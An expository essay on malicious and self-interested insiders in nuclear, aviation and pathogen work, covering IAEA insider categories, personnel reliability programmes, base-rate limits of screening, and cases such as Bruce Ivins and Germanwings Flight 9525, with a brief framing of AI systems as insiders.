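# Malicious and self-interested insiders in high-reliability work, and what carries over to AI systems

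## What an insider is and why reliable organisations assume good faith

An insider is a person whose authorised access, authority or knowledge would let them cause harm. Airline pilots, reactor operators, soldiers who handle nuclear weapons and scientists who handle dangerous pathogens are all insiders. Nearly all of them work honestly for their whole careers. A few have stolen from their workplaces, sabotaged them, killed people, or hidden facts that put others at risk, and organisations have developed safeguards against such acts. People who give AI systems accounts and permissions inside an organisation are now interested in the same safeguards, although most of the experience with them comes from human cases.

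Many of these people work in high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous work for long periods with very few serious accidents. Karlene Roberts, one of the researchers who established the term, counted an organisation among them if it could repeatedly have failed with catastrophic results but had not. She used relative measures, such as collisions per aircraft movement or outages per hour of service, so an organisation can have accidents and still qualify. McKinley, Wood and Moon (2011) describe such an organisation as one that produces its outputs dependably and with little variation. On either definition, the evidence of reliability is a long, steady record. Mistakes happen often enough to show up in that record, but it is much weaker evidence about deliberate harm, because someone who intends harm can work normally for a long time before acting.

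Researchers usually treat a high-reliability organisation as a sociotechnical system, a single system made up of people, machines, rules and organisation. On an aircraft carrier, the system includes the deck crew, the wires that stop landing aircraft, the landing procedures and the chain of command. The approach goes back to studies of mechanised coal mining in Britain around 1950. It suits the study of insiders because a thief or saboteur relies on the rest of the system (an unlocked door, a gap in the records, a colleague who looks away) as much as on his own access.

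Safety means protection against accidents, and security means protection against people who intend harm. One measure can serve both, but they can also conflict. A safety engineer wants doors that open quickly in a fire and information shared with everybody, while a security officer wants locked doors and information limited to a few people. The International Atomic Energy Agency revised its guide for nuclear operators, *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, in 2020. The agency advises designing safety and security measures together so that neither weakens the other.

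### Access, authority and knowledge

The IAEA describes insiders by three attributes: access, authority and knowledge. Access includes physical entry to places and materials, remote entry to computer systems, and the ability to see sensitive information. Authority is the power to carry out operations as part of one's job or to direct others to do so. Knowledge ranges from slight to expert and may include how to get around the protection measures. One attribute can be enough. For example, a manager at headquarters who rarely enters the plant may still be able to issue a counterfeit delivery order. Contractors, vendors, emergency crews and even the regulator's inspectors count as potential insiders if they sometimes have authorised access.

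These attributes let an insider choose the weakest target and the best moment, and spread the act over a long period. They might remove nuclear material in amounts too small for the measuring system to detect, or tamper with safety equipment to prepare for later sabotage.

The IAEA then sorts insiders by intent and by what they do. An unwitting insider means no harm, but an adversary exploits them without their knowledge, for instance through a malicious link in an email. A passive insider adversary only supplies information to someone else. An active insider adversary takes part in the act. Some active insiders use only stealth or deceit, such as ignoring an alarm or opening a door, and others are willing to use force against colleagues.

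The IAEA expects passive and non-violent insiders to give up if they think they will probably be identified. It distinguishes identification from detection, because a non-violent insider may accept that somebody will notice the missing material as long as nobody can tell who took it. Signed records and cameras deter such a person by taking away anonymity, but they lose most of their effect on someone who does not expect to survive the act or does not mind being caught. The IAEA's categories are meant for building scenarios and testing defences, so they are assumptions about behaviour, not measurements of it.

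An insider does not have to be human to have the three attributes. An AI participant, meaning an AI system that acts inside an organisation's work with its own access and permissions, has all three to some degree. Whether it has anything like a motive or a fear of being identified is a separate question.

### Six cases that look alike from outside

The IAEA distinguishes insider adversaries, who act with awareness, intent and motivation, from unwitting insiders, whom someone else uses without their knowledge. Neither description quite fits a technician who signs for an inspection he skipped, or a pilot who hides a diagnosis to keep her licence. Six cases need separate treatment because the people in them want different things and have different reasons to hide what they do.

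A person who makes an honest error wants the right outcome. They have no reason to hide the mistake unless the organisation punishes mistakes, so some organisations adopt a just culture, a policy that protects people who report honest errors but still punishes reckless or deliberate acts.

People who break rules to get the job done do so deliberately, but their aim is the organisation's own output. Colleagues often do the same, and managers often know. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), a study of past failures in nuclear security and other fields, lists putting production before security and improperly waiving rules among the common practices behind those failures. Other people can exploit this laxity. In 1979 David Learned Dale, a subcontractor's temporary employee at a General Electric nuclear plant in North Carolina, walked in with the night shift, used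 known flaws in the access controls, went through an unlocked door and removed uranium dioxide from two cans. *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, by Camp and Williams of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, compares this case with six others.

A self-interested insider hides, falsifies or takes something for personal benefit and accepts the risk to others. Leonid Smirnov, a long-serving and trusted employee of the Luch facility in Podolsk, Russia, stole about 1.5 kilograms of weapons-usable uranium in 1992, taking small quantities while colleagues were out of the room. He wanted a new stove and refrigerator. At Elektrokhimpribor, another Russian plant, a group of staff diverted 5 to 10 per cent of an isotope solution and topped up the rest with distilled water to hide the loss. These people did not want to harm anyone, so better pay or a higher chance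 of being caught might have stopped them.

A malicious insider intends the harm itself, whatever the motive. In 1982 Rodney Wilkinson, who worked with the African National Congress, set off explosives on the steel pressure vessel head of a reactor at South Africa's Koeberg nuclear power station before the plant began operating. Bunn and Sagan think he meant to send a message and did not want to spread radioactivity. Even a malicious insider may therefore limit the harm, though a plant's designers cannot count on it.

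Criminals can coerce a loyal person into helping them. Thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland in 2004. The vault opened only if two managers worked together, so the thieves kidnapped the families of two managers. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, and he was acquitted, which suggests how hard it is to tell coercion from collusion afterwards. Camp and Williams's *Preliminary Results from a Comparative Analysis of Counterintelligence and Insider Threat Mitigation* cites a Sandia study of 23 attempted and successful heists in which coerced insiders were the most common form of inside help.

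Illness can impair the judgement of someone who means no harm and, much more rarely, can make someone want to cause it. The IAEA mentions mental health problems as one way an insider may come to commit a malicious act without an outside recruiter. Illness, concealment and intent to harm can also occur in the same person. The co-pilot who deliberately flew Germanwings Flight 9525 into a French mountainside in 2015 was ill and had hidden his illness from his employer.

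### How reliability is said to arise

Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began research on high-reliability organisations at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. Karl Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. They chose organisations whose technologies were complex and so closely linked that trouble in one part passed quickly to the next, and asked how the members kept these systems from failing.

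*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, by Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, describes aircraft carrier crews as adaptable and flexible in their daily work. This surprised the researchers, who had expected a warship to run by the book, with formal orders passed down a steep hierarchy, as it appeared to on paper. Later writers turned observations of this kind into a principle called deference to expertise, which holds that when events move fast, the decision goes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. One petty officer on the flight deck told the researchers that he was responsible for the lives of his gang, and that in civilian life he was the kind of man one would not like to meet on a dark street. His remark suggests that the work and the people around him brought out good conduct that a background check might not have predicted.

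Weick and Roberts (1993), in *Collective Mind in Organizations*, proposed a mechanism, again based on carrier flight decks. Their "collective mind" is a pattern of careful interaction in which each person acts (contribution), understands that the system consists of connected actions by themselves and others (representation), and fits their own actions to what the joint work needs (subordination). For example, a sailor contributes by setting the tension of the arresting wires. His representation is his picture of how his work connects with that of the pilot, the landing officer and the men clearing the deck, and he subordinates his work by timing it to theirs.

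People do all this with more or less heed, a notion that Weick and Roberts take from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. To act with heed is to act attentively, critically and conscientiously, rather than without thought or concern. Weick and Roberts argue that as heed increases, people understand unfolding events better and the organisation makes fewer errors.

The scale runs from careless to careful and does not include hostility. Each part of the model assumes good faith. A contribution helps the others only if it is what it appears to be. A shared picture of the system is accurate only if members give honest signals. Subordination requires people who want the joint action to succeed. A malicious insider can be very good at contributing and at understanding how everyone's actions connect, which a saboteur needs to know, and he can imitate subordination for years.

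People can also cooperate heedfully for a bad purpose. The thieves at Elektrokhimpribor, who included the director of stable isotope production, the deputy head of finance, engineers, chemists and technicians, pooled what they knew to exploit the plant's weak points. Each fitted his part to the others' with some care, so by the model's standards they interrelated fairly well.

Deference to expertise carries a similar risk. It gives authority to the people with the most knowledge when nobody has time to check their decisions, and authority and knowledge are two of the attributes that make an insider dangerous. The third support of reliability is free reporting of mistakes, which works because the person who knows about a mistake is usually the person who made it. Someone who caused the outcome on purpose won't report it, or will report it falsely. The nuclear industry's institutions reflect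 this difference between mistakes and deliberate acts. Operators routinely share safety incidents through the IAEA and the World Association of Nuclear Operators, but in 2014 Bunn and Sagan found nothing comparable for security incidents.

A defender of the theory can reply that high-reliability organisations have many cross-checks, which catch a wrong setting whether or not it was deliberate. This is true of many acts, so safety measures also help against insiders. But cross-checks against error depend on two people seldom making the same mistake at the same time. Two people who conspire fail together deliberately, and one person who knows the check can time an act to avoid it. The checkers may also be the insiders. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, guards committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities.

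### What trust buys

Trust saves time. A deck crew that had to verify every hand signal before acting on it could not land aircraft at any useful rate. Trust also brings in information, because people report their own mistakes and doubts to colleagues they expect to treat them fairly. And it sustains effort. Organisations that regard their staff as a carefully screened elite, such as intelligence agencies and many nuclear operators, have good reasons to stress loyalty and morale because, as Bunn and Sagan observe, they make operations more effective.

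Some industries rely much less on good faith. Diamond mines and casinos assume that employees may steal, inspect them, and accept that small thefts still happen. A casino can treat small losses as a cost of business, but a plant that holds weapons-usable uranium cannot. The plant therefore needs both stricter control than a casino and more willing cooperation from the people it controls.

Suspicion can also fall on a whole group, most of whom have done nothing. After the Indian army attacked Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple in June 1984, officials suggested moving the Sikh bodyguards of the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, to the outer perimeter of her compound. She refused, reasoning that she could not claim to be secular if she removed members of one community from her own house. On 31 October two Sikh guards killed her, one of them a long-standing bodyguard and a personal favourite.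 Her security chief said afterwards that the new security arrangements had aimed to stop an attack from outside. Her reason for refusing was serious, though the decision looks terrible in hindsight, and the transfer would have marked every loyal Sikh in the unit as suspect.

Stressing loyalty helps the work, but it also weakens managers' judgement of risk. Bunn and Sagan describe how leaders who keep praising their own staff as more loyal than those of other institutions come to believe that insiders are a problem elsewhere. They also warn of a halo effect, in which managers assume that a well-liked employee must be trustworthy. This helps insiders because, as Camp and Williams note, trusted members of a workforce tend to attract less suspicion of a malicious act.

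### How often it happens

According to Bunn and Sagan, insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the remaining cases, someone took bulk material without being noticed at the time, and Bunn and Sagan infer that insiders did this too. Such thefts are few, and the finding doesn't measure the share of employees who steal, which is certainly tiny.

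The best-known count of sabotage comes from a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission study, which listed 32 possibly deliberate acts of damage from 1974 to 1980, or between four and five a year, at 24 sites where reactors were running or under construction. Insiders were blamed for most of them, though some may have been accidents. Bunn and Sagan take the count from a 1983 *New York Times* report. Suspected cases still occur. In 2012 engine coolant turned up in the oil system of an emergency diesel generator at the San Onofre plant in California, and the company's own investigation found evidence of potential tampering.

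Few insider incidents have detailed public accounts. The fullest collection that Camp and Williams could find in 2020 had seven nuclear and radiological cases, compared with more than 150 known cases of espionage in the United States since 1947. Money motivated the insiders in five of the seven, and three of those five followed the economic collapse that came with the end of the Soviet Union. Two of the seven perpetrators were temporary contract workers. Seven cases are too few to generalise from these proportions. The sample also leans towards insiders who were caught, though it includes the 2014 sabotage of the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium, whose perpetrator nobody has identified. Operators have reasons to keep incidents quiet, such as embarrassment and the loss of public confidence, so the true number is probably higher than the public one.

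There is no comparable agreed figure for airlines, because investigators and governments have disagreed about whether pilots caused certain crashes deliberately. Any total depends on whose conclusions it uses.

### The safeguards

Organisations use six kinds of safeguard against these people. In screening, employers check people before granting access, repeat the checks, and withdraw clearance when doubts arise. Under self-reporting, organisations ask members to declare their own illness, debts or other unfitness. They also rely on observation by colleagues, who may notice a change in someone and tell a supervisor. Two-person rules and the separation of duties are designed for the possibility that one member may already be untrustworthy, and are meant to stop that member from acting alone, or from both acting and concealing it. Limits on access reduce what any one person can reach, and checks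 on seals, stocks and records show what has gone missing. In an inquiry after the event, investigators try to establish whether somebody meant the harm.

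## Screening people and withdrawing their clearance

Employers screen people on the assumption that those who may do harm show signs of it beforehand, perhaps in a criminal record, a medical file, a debt or a change in conduct, and that someone can find the signs in time. Officials who run a personnel reliability programme routinely act on this assumption by certifying people for dangerous duties, continuing to watch them, and removing them when doubts arise. The best-known programme covers the Americans who handle, guard or could launch nuclear weapons.

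### From investigation to removal

The Department of Defense sets out the rules in its manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, last amended in 2022). Commanders first decide which jobs need certification, and they must keep the number to a minimum. People in "critical" positions, such as bomber pilots and missile crews, have both access to a weapon and the technical knowledge to misuse it. People in "controlled" positions, such as the crane operators who lift the weapon, have access but not that knowledge. Clerks and cooks in the same unit need no certification.

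Investigators check the candidate's background to the standard of a Top Secret clearance for critical positions and a Secret clearance for controlled ones, and repeat the check every five years. A doctor, or another medical reviewer with special training, reads the candidate's health records. Only this reviewer decides which facts count as a medical concern. The reviewer also advises on whether the candidate is suitable for the duties, but does not make the final decision. If the records don't contain enough information, the reviewer examines the candidate and arranges a mental health consultation if there are signs that one is needed. Candidates also take drug tests.

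A named certifying official then makes the decision. This official reads the personnel file and interviews the candidate in person, and must not combine the interview with a routine briefing for newcomers. The criteria include mental alertness, emotional stability, allegiance to the United States and a positive attitude to nuclear weapons duty. The official also considers the candidate's finances, criminal conduct, drinking, drug use and respect for security rules. Under each heading, the Department of Defense lists facts that count against a person and circumstances that make those facts less serious. Unpaid debts, for instance, count less against a candidate if they followed a divorce or the loss of a job. The department asks the official for "an overall common sense judgment". This lets officials treat people as individuals, but two officials could read the same file and reach different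 decisions.

If a unit needs a person before the investigators have finished, the official may grant interim certification. Entry guards get a list that marks the person as interim, and two people with interim certification may not work together as a two-person team. Screening and the two-person rule support each other, because a second person is a safeguard only if that person is trustworthy.

After certification, the official must observe each member often enough to judge their reliability, and members must report anything about themselves or one another that might affect it. For members who spend long periods out of sight, such as reservists, the official uses extra interviews, drug tests, credit and criminal record checks, and calls to civilian employers.

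An official who has doubts about someone can suspend them from nuclear duties without opening a case for removal. Doubt is enough because suspension is reversible and carries no finding against the person. Suspension lasts up to three months, or up to a year with extensions. Suspected suicidal behaviour and alcohol-related incidents always lead to it, and a course of medication or a period of stress may too.

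Permanent removal, or decertification, takes longer. The certifying official has 15 working days to give the person written reasons. A separate reviewing official looks at every case, may ask the person for an explanation, and decides within another 15 working days. If this official agrees, the removal goes on the person's permanent record. Removal is mandatory for reasons that include severe substance use disorder, drug trafficking, the loss of a security clearance, and any past use of a drug that can cause flashbacks. It is also mandatory if the certifying official loses confidence in the person, so one officer's opinion is enough if a second officer approves it.

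This automatic review largely serves as an appeal. The armed services must give people due process, but the department lets them design the procedures. Someone who has lost certification can regain it only if the reason for losing it no longer applies and the head of the service or agency agrees. After an alcohol use disorder, regaining certification requires intensive treatment, a year of aftercare and a favourable psychological evaluation.

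### How other programmes differ

The Energy Department runs a Human Reliability Program, under Part 712 of its regulations, for people who work on nuclear explosives or with large quantities of weapons-usable material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, requires power companies to check anyone who will enter the sensitive parts of a plant unescorted. Its access authorisation rules cover background and character, and its fitness-for-duty rules cover drugs, alcohol and fatigue. Laboratories must assess the suitability of people who work with the most dangerous pathogens, which US regulators call Tier 1 agents.

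| Programme | Who decides | Psychological review | Renewal of checks | Ways to contest a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons units | A certifying official | Health records, with a consultation if they suggest a need | Every five years | A second official reviews every removal |
| Energy Department | A department official | An interview every year and a written test every third year | Every year | A hearing before an administrative judge |
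| Nuclear power plants | The operating company | A written test, with an interview for key staff or after a doubtful result | Every five years, or three for key staff | The company's own review procedure |
| Tier 1 pathogens | The laboratory, after federal approval | The laboratory's choice | Federal approval lasts up to three years | The federal agency reviews its own refusals |

The military relies on commanders who see their people every day and can order them to other work, and it requires less psychological testing than the civilian nuclear programmes do. A nuclear power company takes on thousands of contractors for a few weeks when a reactor shuts down for refuelling, and it knows most of them only through their paperwork. Standardised tests and random drug screening partly make up for this. Each year, the company must carry out enough random drug tests to equal half its workforce.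 Pathogen laboratories have the most freedom. The FBI checks each applicant against a list of disqualifying facts, such as a serious criminal conviction or a commitment to a mental institution, and the laboratory designs the rest of the screening.

The military rules have changed little in the past two years. In July 2026, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list of current manuals from the Department of War (the name the Defense Department adopted in September 2025), still showed the 2015 text with its 2022 amendment. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program PRP Explained* (2025), an article for people who hold clearances, lists the same grounds for mandatory removal. The Air Force replaced its 2018 supplement with the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024). The rules for civilian reactors may change more. In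 May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and to remove unnecessary burdens from the reactor security rules.

The armed services have also reformed their reliability programmes because of the administrative burden. In 2012 the Air Force programme covered 12,000 airmen and took nearly 38,000 hours of work at base level, or about three hours per person, according to an internal assessment reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force rewrote its manual in 2014 to remove requirements that individual bases had added. *Independent Review of DOD's Nuclear Enterprise* (MacDonald, 2014) recounts that scandals, including missile officers cheating on exams, prompted an outside review of the nuclear forces the same year. The services then changed their reliability programmes to cut administrative work, according to *Defense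 Nuclear Enterprise*, a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Less paperwork may give supervisors more time to watch people, but it may also remove a form that would have raised a doubt about someone.

### What the removal figures measure

*Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) contains the longest public series of removals. Herbert Abrams, a doctor at Stanford University, used the Defense Department's annual reports from 1975 to 1990. Over those 16 years the services removed about 66,000 people from the programme. In 1975 they certified 119,625 people and removed 5,128 of them, or 4.3 per cent. In 1990 they certified 66,510 and removed 1,900, or 2.9 per cent. The rate stayed between 4 and 5 per cent until 1983, dropped to 3.6 per cent in 1984, and settled at around 3 per cent.

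Drug abuse was the most common reason for removal, at 30 per cent. Mental, physical or character traits that might make a person unreliable accounted for 20 per cent, and courts martial, serious civil convictions and contempt for authority for 16 per cent. Poor attitude accounted for 15 per cent, alcohol for about a tenth, and negligence for 8 per cent. Officials had no category for intended sabotage or theft.

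The rate may have fallen because monitoring had become slack, or because the services were choosing better people at the start. Abrams found no evidence of slackness. He attributed most of the fall to drug testing and the "zero tolerance" policy, which the armed forces introduced in 1981. In surveys, the share of service members who reported using drugs in the previous month fell from 27 per cent in 1980 to about 14 per cent in 1985. So the removal rate fell largely because young soldiers were smoking less marijuana, and it would have fallen in the same way even if the number of potential saboteurs had not changed.

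Abrams then concluded that at least 1,900 unstable people were still serving in the nuclear forces at any one time, the same number that the services removed in 1990. The removals don't support this conclusion because they are a yearly total, and the number of such people in post on a given day also depends on how long officials take to notice them. If that takes six months on average, 1,900 removals a year imply about 950 such people in post at any moment, and if it takes two years they imply 3,800. Nobody knows the delay, and the calculation leaves out anyone whom officials never notice. "Unstable" is also a loose description of a group that includes people who lost certification for a bad attitude.

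The cases that the programme missed are a better reason for his worry. Within about a year, four people who had been through the programme and were connected with the Bangor submarine base in Washington State were linked to violent deaths. In January 1989 Patrick Jelly, an 18-year-old marine, shot himself in a guard tower after weeks of talking about suicide and claiming to be a reincarnated soldier. That July Tommy Metcalf, a technician on a submarine that carried 24 nuclear missiles, suffocated an elderly couple. In August police arrested William Pawlyk, a former commander of a submarine group at the base, for stabbing two people to death. In January 1990 Shyam Drizpaul, another submarine technician, killed two crewmates, a pawnshop clerk and then himself, though a lawyer for his family disputed the official account.

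The Navy said it had found no fault in Metcalf's screening. Drizpaul had a reputation for heavy drinking, carried an unregistered handgun and said he had trained as an assassin, but nobody had told his superiors. These cases show that people capable of killing held certification while recent reviews found nothing wrong. They do not show that a disaster was close, since none of the four touched a nuclear weapon in the course of these acts.

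Nobody can tell how many dangerous people a programme stops without knowing what the people it removed would have done if they had stayed. The services could not leave doubtful people in charge of warheads to find out. Most of the 66,000 would presumably have harmed nobody. The programme may also deter dangerous people from applying, and the figures don't count them. There is still a good case for removing someone who is drunk on duty, since accidents matter too. But that case rests on ordinary unreliability, which is common, and the figures don't show how well officials detect malice.

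### The arithmetic of rare traits

When a trait's base rate (the share of people in a population who have it) is very low, even a fairly accurate test for it mostly flags people who don't have it. The standard illustration comes from the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a study conducted by a committee of scientists with the Energy Department's employee screening in mind.

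The committee imagined giving 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which it thought was better than a real polygraph could achieve. An index of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. At 0.90, a randomly chosen spy has a more suspicious result than a randomly chosen loyal employee nine times out of ten. An examiner must still choose a threshold, the level of bodily response above which a person fails, and the committee calculated the results at two thresholds.

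| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Strict | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

With the sensitive threshold, the test catches 8 of the 10 spies. It also fails 1,598 of the 9,990 loyal employees, or 16 per cent. The chance that a person who fails is a spy equals the number of spies who fail divided by everyone who fails:

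8 ÷ (8 + 1,598) = 0.005, or about 1 in 200.

There are so many errors because the loyal group is so large. Sixteen per cent of nearly 10,000 people is about 1,600, while 80 per cent of 10 people is 8.

With a stricter threshold for failing someone, almost all the loyal staff pass. Only 39 of them fail, and the chance that a person who fails is a spy rises to 2 in 41, or about 1 in 20. But 8 of the 10 spies now pass. The employer learns very little from a pass, because the chance that a person who passes is a spy is about 1 in 1,245, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the test. Moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other. Reducing both would require a more accurate test.

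The same test does much better on a common trait. If 1,000 of the 10,000 employees had the trait, the sensitive threshold would catch 800 of them and wrongly fail about 1,440 others, so more than a third of the people who failed would have the trait. This helps to explain why reliability programmes remove so many drug users. In the early 1980s drug use was common in the armed forces, and a urine test measures it far more directly than any interview measures loyalty. Sabotage is far rarer. If one employee in 100,000 were a saboteur, the sensitive threshold would fail about 20,000 innocent people for each saboteur it caught.

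Doctors deal with this problem by following a cheap screening test with a better one. The National Research Council pointed out that the polygraph has no such follow-up, and advised employers to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. A reliability programme is a series of imperfect checks, which in theory should do better than one check, but the Council's committee found no serious study of such a series for security screening. The gain also depends on the checks making different mistakes. An investigator, a doctor and a certifying official who all rely on what the candidate chose to write on a form can all be wrong for the same reason. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats several safeguards that people had assumed were independent.

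Defenders of the polygraph reply that it deters spies and prompts people to confess. The committee accepted that it probably has some use for both, but only if people believe that the test works. The committee also worried that trained opponents may be able to alter their bodily responses, and that managers may relax other precautions because everyone has passed. The Energy Department later reduced its screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. The military still gives random polygraph tests to people in certain nuclear command and control positions.

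### People who change after the check

Even a perfect background check would cover only a person's past. Bunn and Sagan argue that trust in background checks is one form of the belief that insider problems happen elsewhere. Checks often miss the signs, as they did with Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow and passed his lie detector tests. In many other cases there was nothing to find, because the employee turned to crime only after years in the job. The principal guard who killed Ahmed Wali Karzai, the Afghan president's brother, in 2011 had worked with the family for seven years.

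Regular re-investigation shortens the time such a change can go unnoticed, but a five-year interval still leaves a long gap. It also does not help with coercion, since someone whose family has been kidnapped may have a clean record. Bunn and Sagan do not dismiss screening, but they advise managers to keep the other protections against theft even when the managers believe that all their employees are trustworthy.

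### Bruce Ivins

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually identified its suspect as Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for two decades at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He had helped investigators analyse the evidence. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case never went to trial. The Justice Department closed the investigation in 2010 and named him as the sole culprit.

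A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists then studied his psychiatric records with a federal court's permission, and published its findings in 2011. It found a long history of mental disturbance beginning before the Army hired him in 1980, including an obsession with a student sorority whose houses he had broken into. In 2000 he told a therapist about a plan to poison a young woman. He kept his access to anthrax even though the therapist raised the alarm. The panel concluded that his history would have disqualified him from a security clearance if the Army had known of it.

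Ivins had left much of this off his forms, but he had also signed releases that would have let the Army see his treatment records, and nobody followed them up. The other checks therefore depended, in effect, on the account of a man with a great deal to hide. In the panel's view, the information was available to anyone who asked. It described a failure to collect information, which an employer could correct by reading the files it already had a right to see.

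The panel also thought that the records supported the FBI's conclusion, which is much more open to dispute. A committee of the US National Academies reported in the same year that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. They were genetically consistent with those in a flask that Ivins kept, but many other people had had access to its contents. Investigators found no direct evidence that he had prepared the powder or posted the letters, and some former colleagues doubted that he could have made the powder unnoticed. The psychiatrist who led the panel had advised the FBI for years. The FBI had also long pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the government cleared and paid a settlement worth about $5.8 million.

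Ivins passed a polygraph test in 2002. After he became the main suspect, examiners reread the charts and concluded that he had used techniques to defeat the test. They may have been right, since the National Research Council had warned that such techniques could work. But it had also criticised studies in which examiners already knew the evidence against the person, and the second reading of Ivins's charts had this weakness.

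If Ivins was guilty, the Army could have kept a murderer away from anthrax and failed to do so. If he was innocent, closer screening would still have removed him, but it would not have stopped the attack. The panel examined one man's records because the FBI already suspected him. To judge how well such records predict violence, one would also need to know how many laboratory scientists have similar histories and never hurt anyone. In a study that Abrams cites, the Navy discharged about 1 in 12 of 11,000 recruits for psychiatric illness during their first enlistment. Mental illness is common and attacks with laboratory pathogens are very rare, so a rule that excluded everyone with a psychiatric history would produce false alarms on the scale of the polygraph example.

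His file recorded a history of burglary and a stated plan to poison someone, which were more informative than a diagnosis. Such facts are much rarer than depression or anxiety, and they bear more obviously on whether a person should have access to anthrax. If this kind of screening works, it probably works by identifying specific conduct like this.

### Whether to extend the programmes to biology

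The accusation against Ivins led the US government to consider a national reliability programme for everyone who worked with dangerous pathogens. The Army already had one for its own laboratories. Supporters could point to the small number of people involved, the harm one skilled person could do, and the similar checks that soldiers and reactor staff had long put up with.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the government, recommended against a national programme in 2009. It found little evidence that such measures could identify people who would go on to cause harm, though it did not claim to have shown that the programmes fail. It preferred to strengthen existing federal checks and local practices, and to encourage a culture in which scientists took responsibility for one another's conduct. Nuclear programmes had by then run for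 decades, but their records, like the removal figures, could not show whether the programmes worked.

Scientists also had practical objections. A university has no commander who can question a researcher about debts or drinking and then reassign them, and few universities have doctors who know how to judge fitness for such duties. Researchers feared that intrusive checks would drive good people out of the field, including foreign scientists whose backgrounds are hard to investigate, and that vaccine research would suffer. They also worried that people would avoid psychiatric treatment if a medical record could end their careers. That would deprive a screening programme of some of the information it relies on.

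Pathogens are also harder to guard than uranium. Anthrax occurs in soil in many parts of the world, and a trace of it can grow into a large supply, so someone turned away by one laboratory may find it elsewhere. This weakens the case for treating biologists like missile crews but does not remove it, because a research institute has well-studied strains and the equipment and expertise to grow them, which a beginner with a soil sample lacks.

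The government chose a narrower version. In 2010 President Obama ordered officials to identify the pathogens that posed the greatest risk, and rules issued in 2012 placed anthrax, Ebola virus, smallpox virus and several others in Tier 1. A laboratory that holds any of these must assess people before they get access and keep assessing them afterwards. The government did not prescribe a particular psychological test or removal procedure, so a university can fit the scheme to the way it works. However, two laboratories that hold the same organism may reach different decisions about the same person.

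## Relying on people to report their own unfitness

Employers check people at intervals, so between checks they rely on those people to report changes in their own fitness. Airlines rely on this heavily. A young airline pilot in Europe needs a Class 1 medical certificate, which lasts a year. An aero-medical examiner, a doctor trained in aviation medicine, renews it after a physical examination and a conversation to look for signs of mental illness. If a pilot's health declines during the year, European rules require them to stop flying and consult an examiner, who decides whether they can return to work. Pilots must also ask an examiner's advice when they start taking any medicine regularly.

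Regulators call it self-declaration when pilots report their own unfitness. It assumes that pilots notice when they are no longer fit and will say so even if they could lose their work. Relying on it makes sense because pilots usually know about an illness before anyone else does. For its *Final Report* (2016) on the crash of Germanwings Flight 9525, the BEA, France's air accident authority, consulted psychiatrists, who generally agreed that sudden psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) is rare and impossible to predict. An illness that comes in cycles may leave no trace between episodes, and a patient can pretend to be well. Most of the psychiatrists thought that thorough psychiatric testing of every pilot would ground healthy pilots for long periods and achieve little.

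### Germanwings Flight 9525

Lufthansa selected the future co-pilot for training in April 2008, when he was 20. He passed its tests of reasoning and personality and received an unrestricted medical certificate. That August he became severely depressed and had suicidal thoughts, and in November he interrupted his training. He was still ill in April 2009, when he applied to renew his certificate and declared on the form that he had been in hospital. Lufthansa's medical centre withheld the certificate.

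In late July the centre gave him a new medical certificate, after his own psychiatrist and psychotherapist had reported that he had recovered. It came with a waiver that would make the certificate invalid if the depression returned. The waiver did not require him to see a psychiatrist again or to be examined more often. He had stopped taking antidepressants only that month, and the BEA doubted that this was long enough to confirm that he was stable. A second opinion might not have changed the outcome, since the US aviation regulator, the FAA, read his doctors' reports in 2010 and also certified him, after first refusing. For the next five years, examiners who knew his history renewed the certificate each time after talking to him and observing him.

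In December 2014 he began to complain of poor sleep and failing eyesight. Several eye specialists found no physical cause. In February 2015 a doctor diagnosed an anxiety disorder and a psychosomatic disorder and referred him to a psychiatrist, who prescribed an antidepressant. On 10 March the same doctor suspected psychosis and recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital. His doctors also signed him off work several times, but it was up to him to send the sick notes to Germanwings.

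| Date of note, 2015 | Length of sick leave | Did Germanwings receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 8 days | No |
| 22 February | 3 days | Apparently, since he was off sick on those days |
| 9 March | Unknown | No |
| 12 March | 19 days | No |
| 18 March | 5 days | Apparently, since he was off sick on those days |

The sick note of 12 March would have kept him at home until the end of the month, but he seems to have handed in a different one that expired on 22 March, and he flew the next day.

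On the morning of 24 March the co-pilot and his captain flew from Düsseldorf to Barcelona. While the captain was out of the cockpit for a few minutes, the co-pilot set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet several times. Nobody noticed, because the aircraft was already descending on the controllers' instructions and the autopilot was in a mode in which the changes did not affect the aircraft's path. The BEA thinks this may have been a rehearsal.

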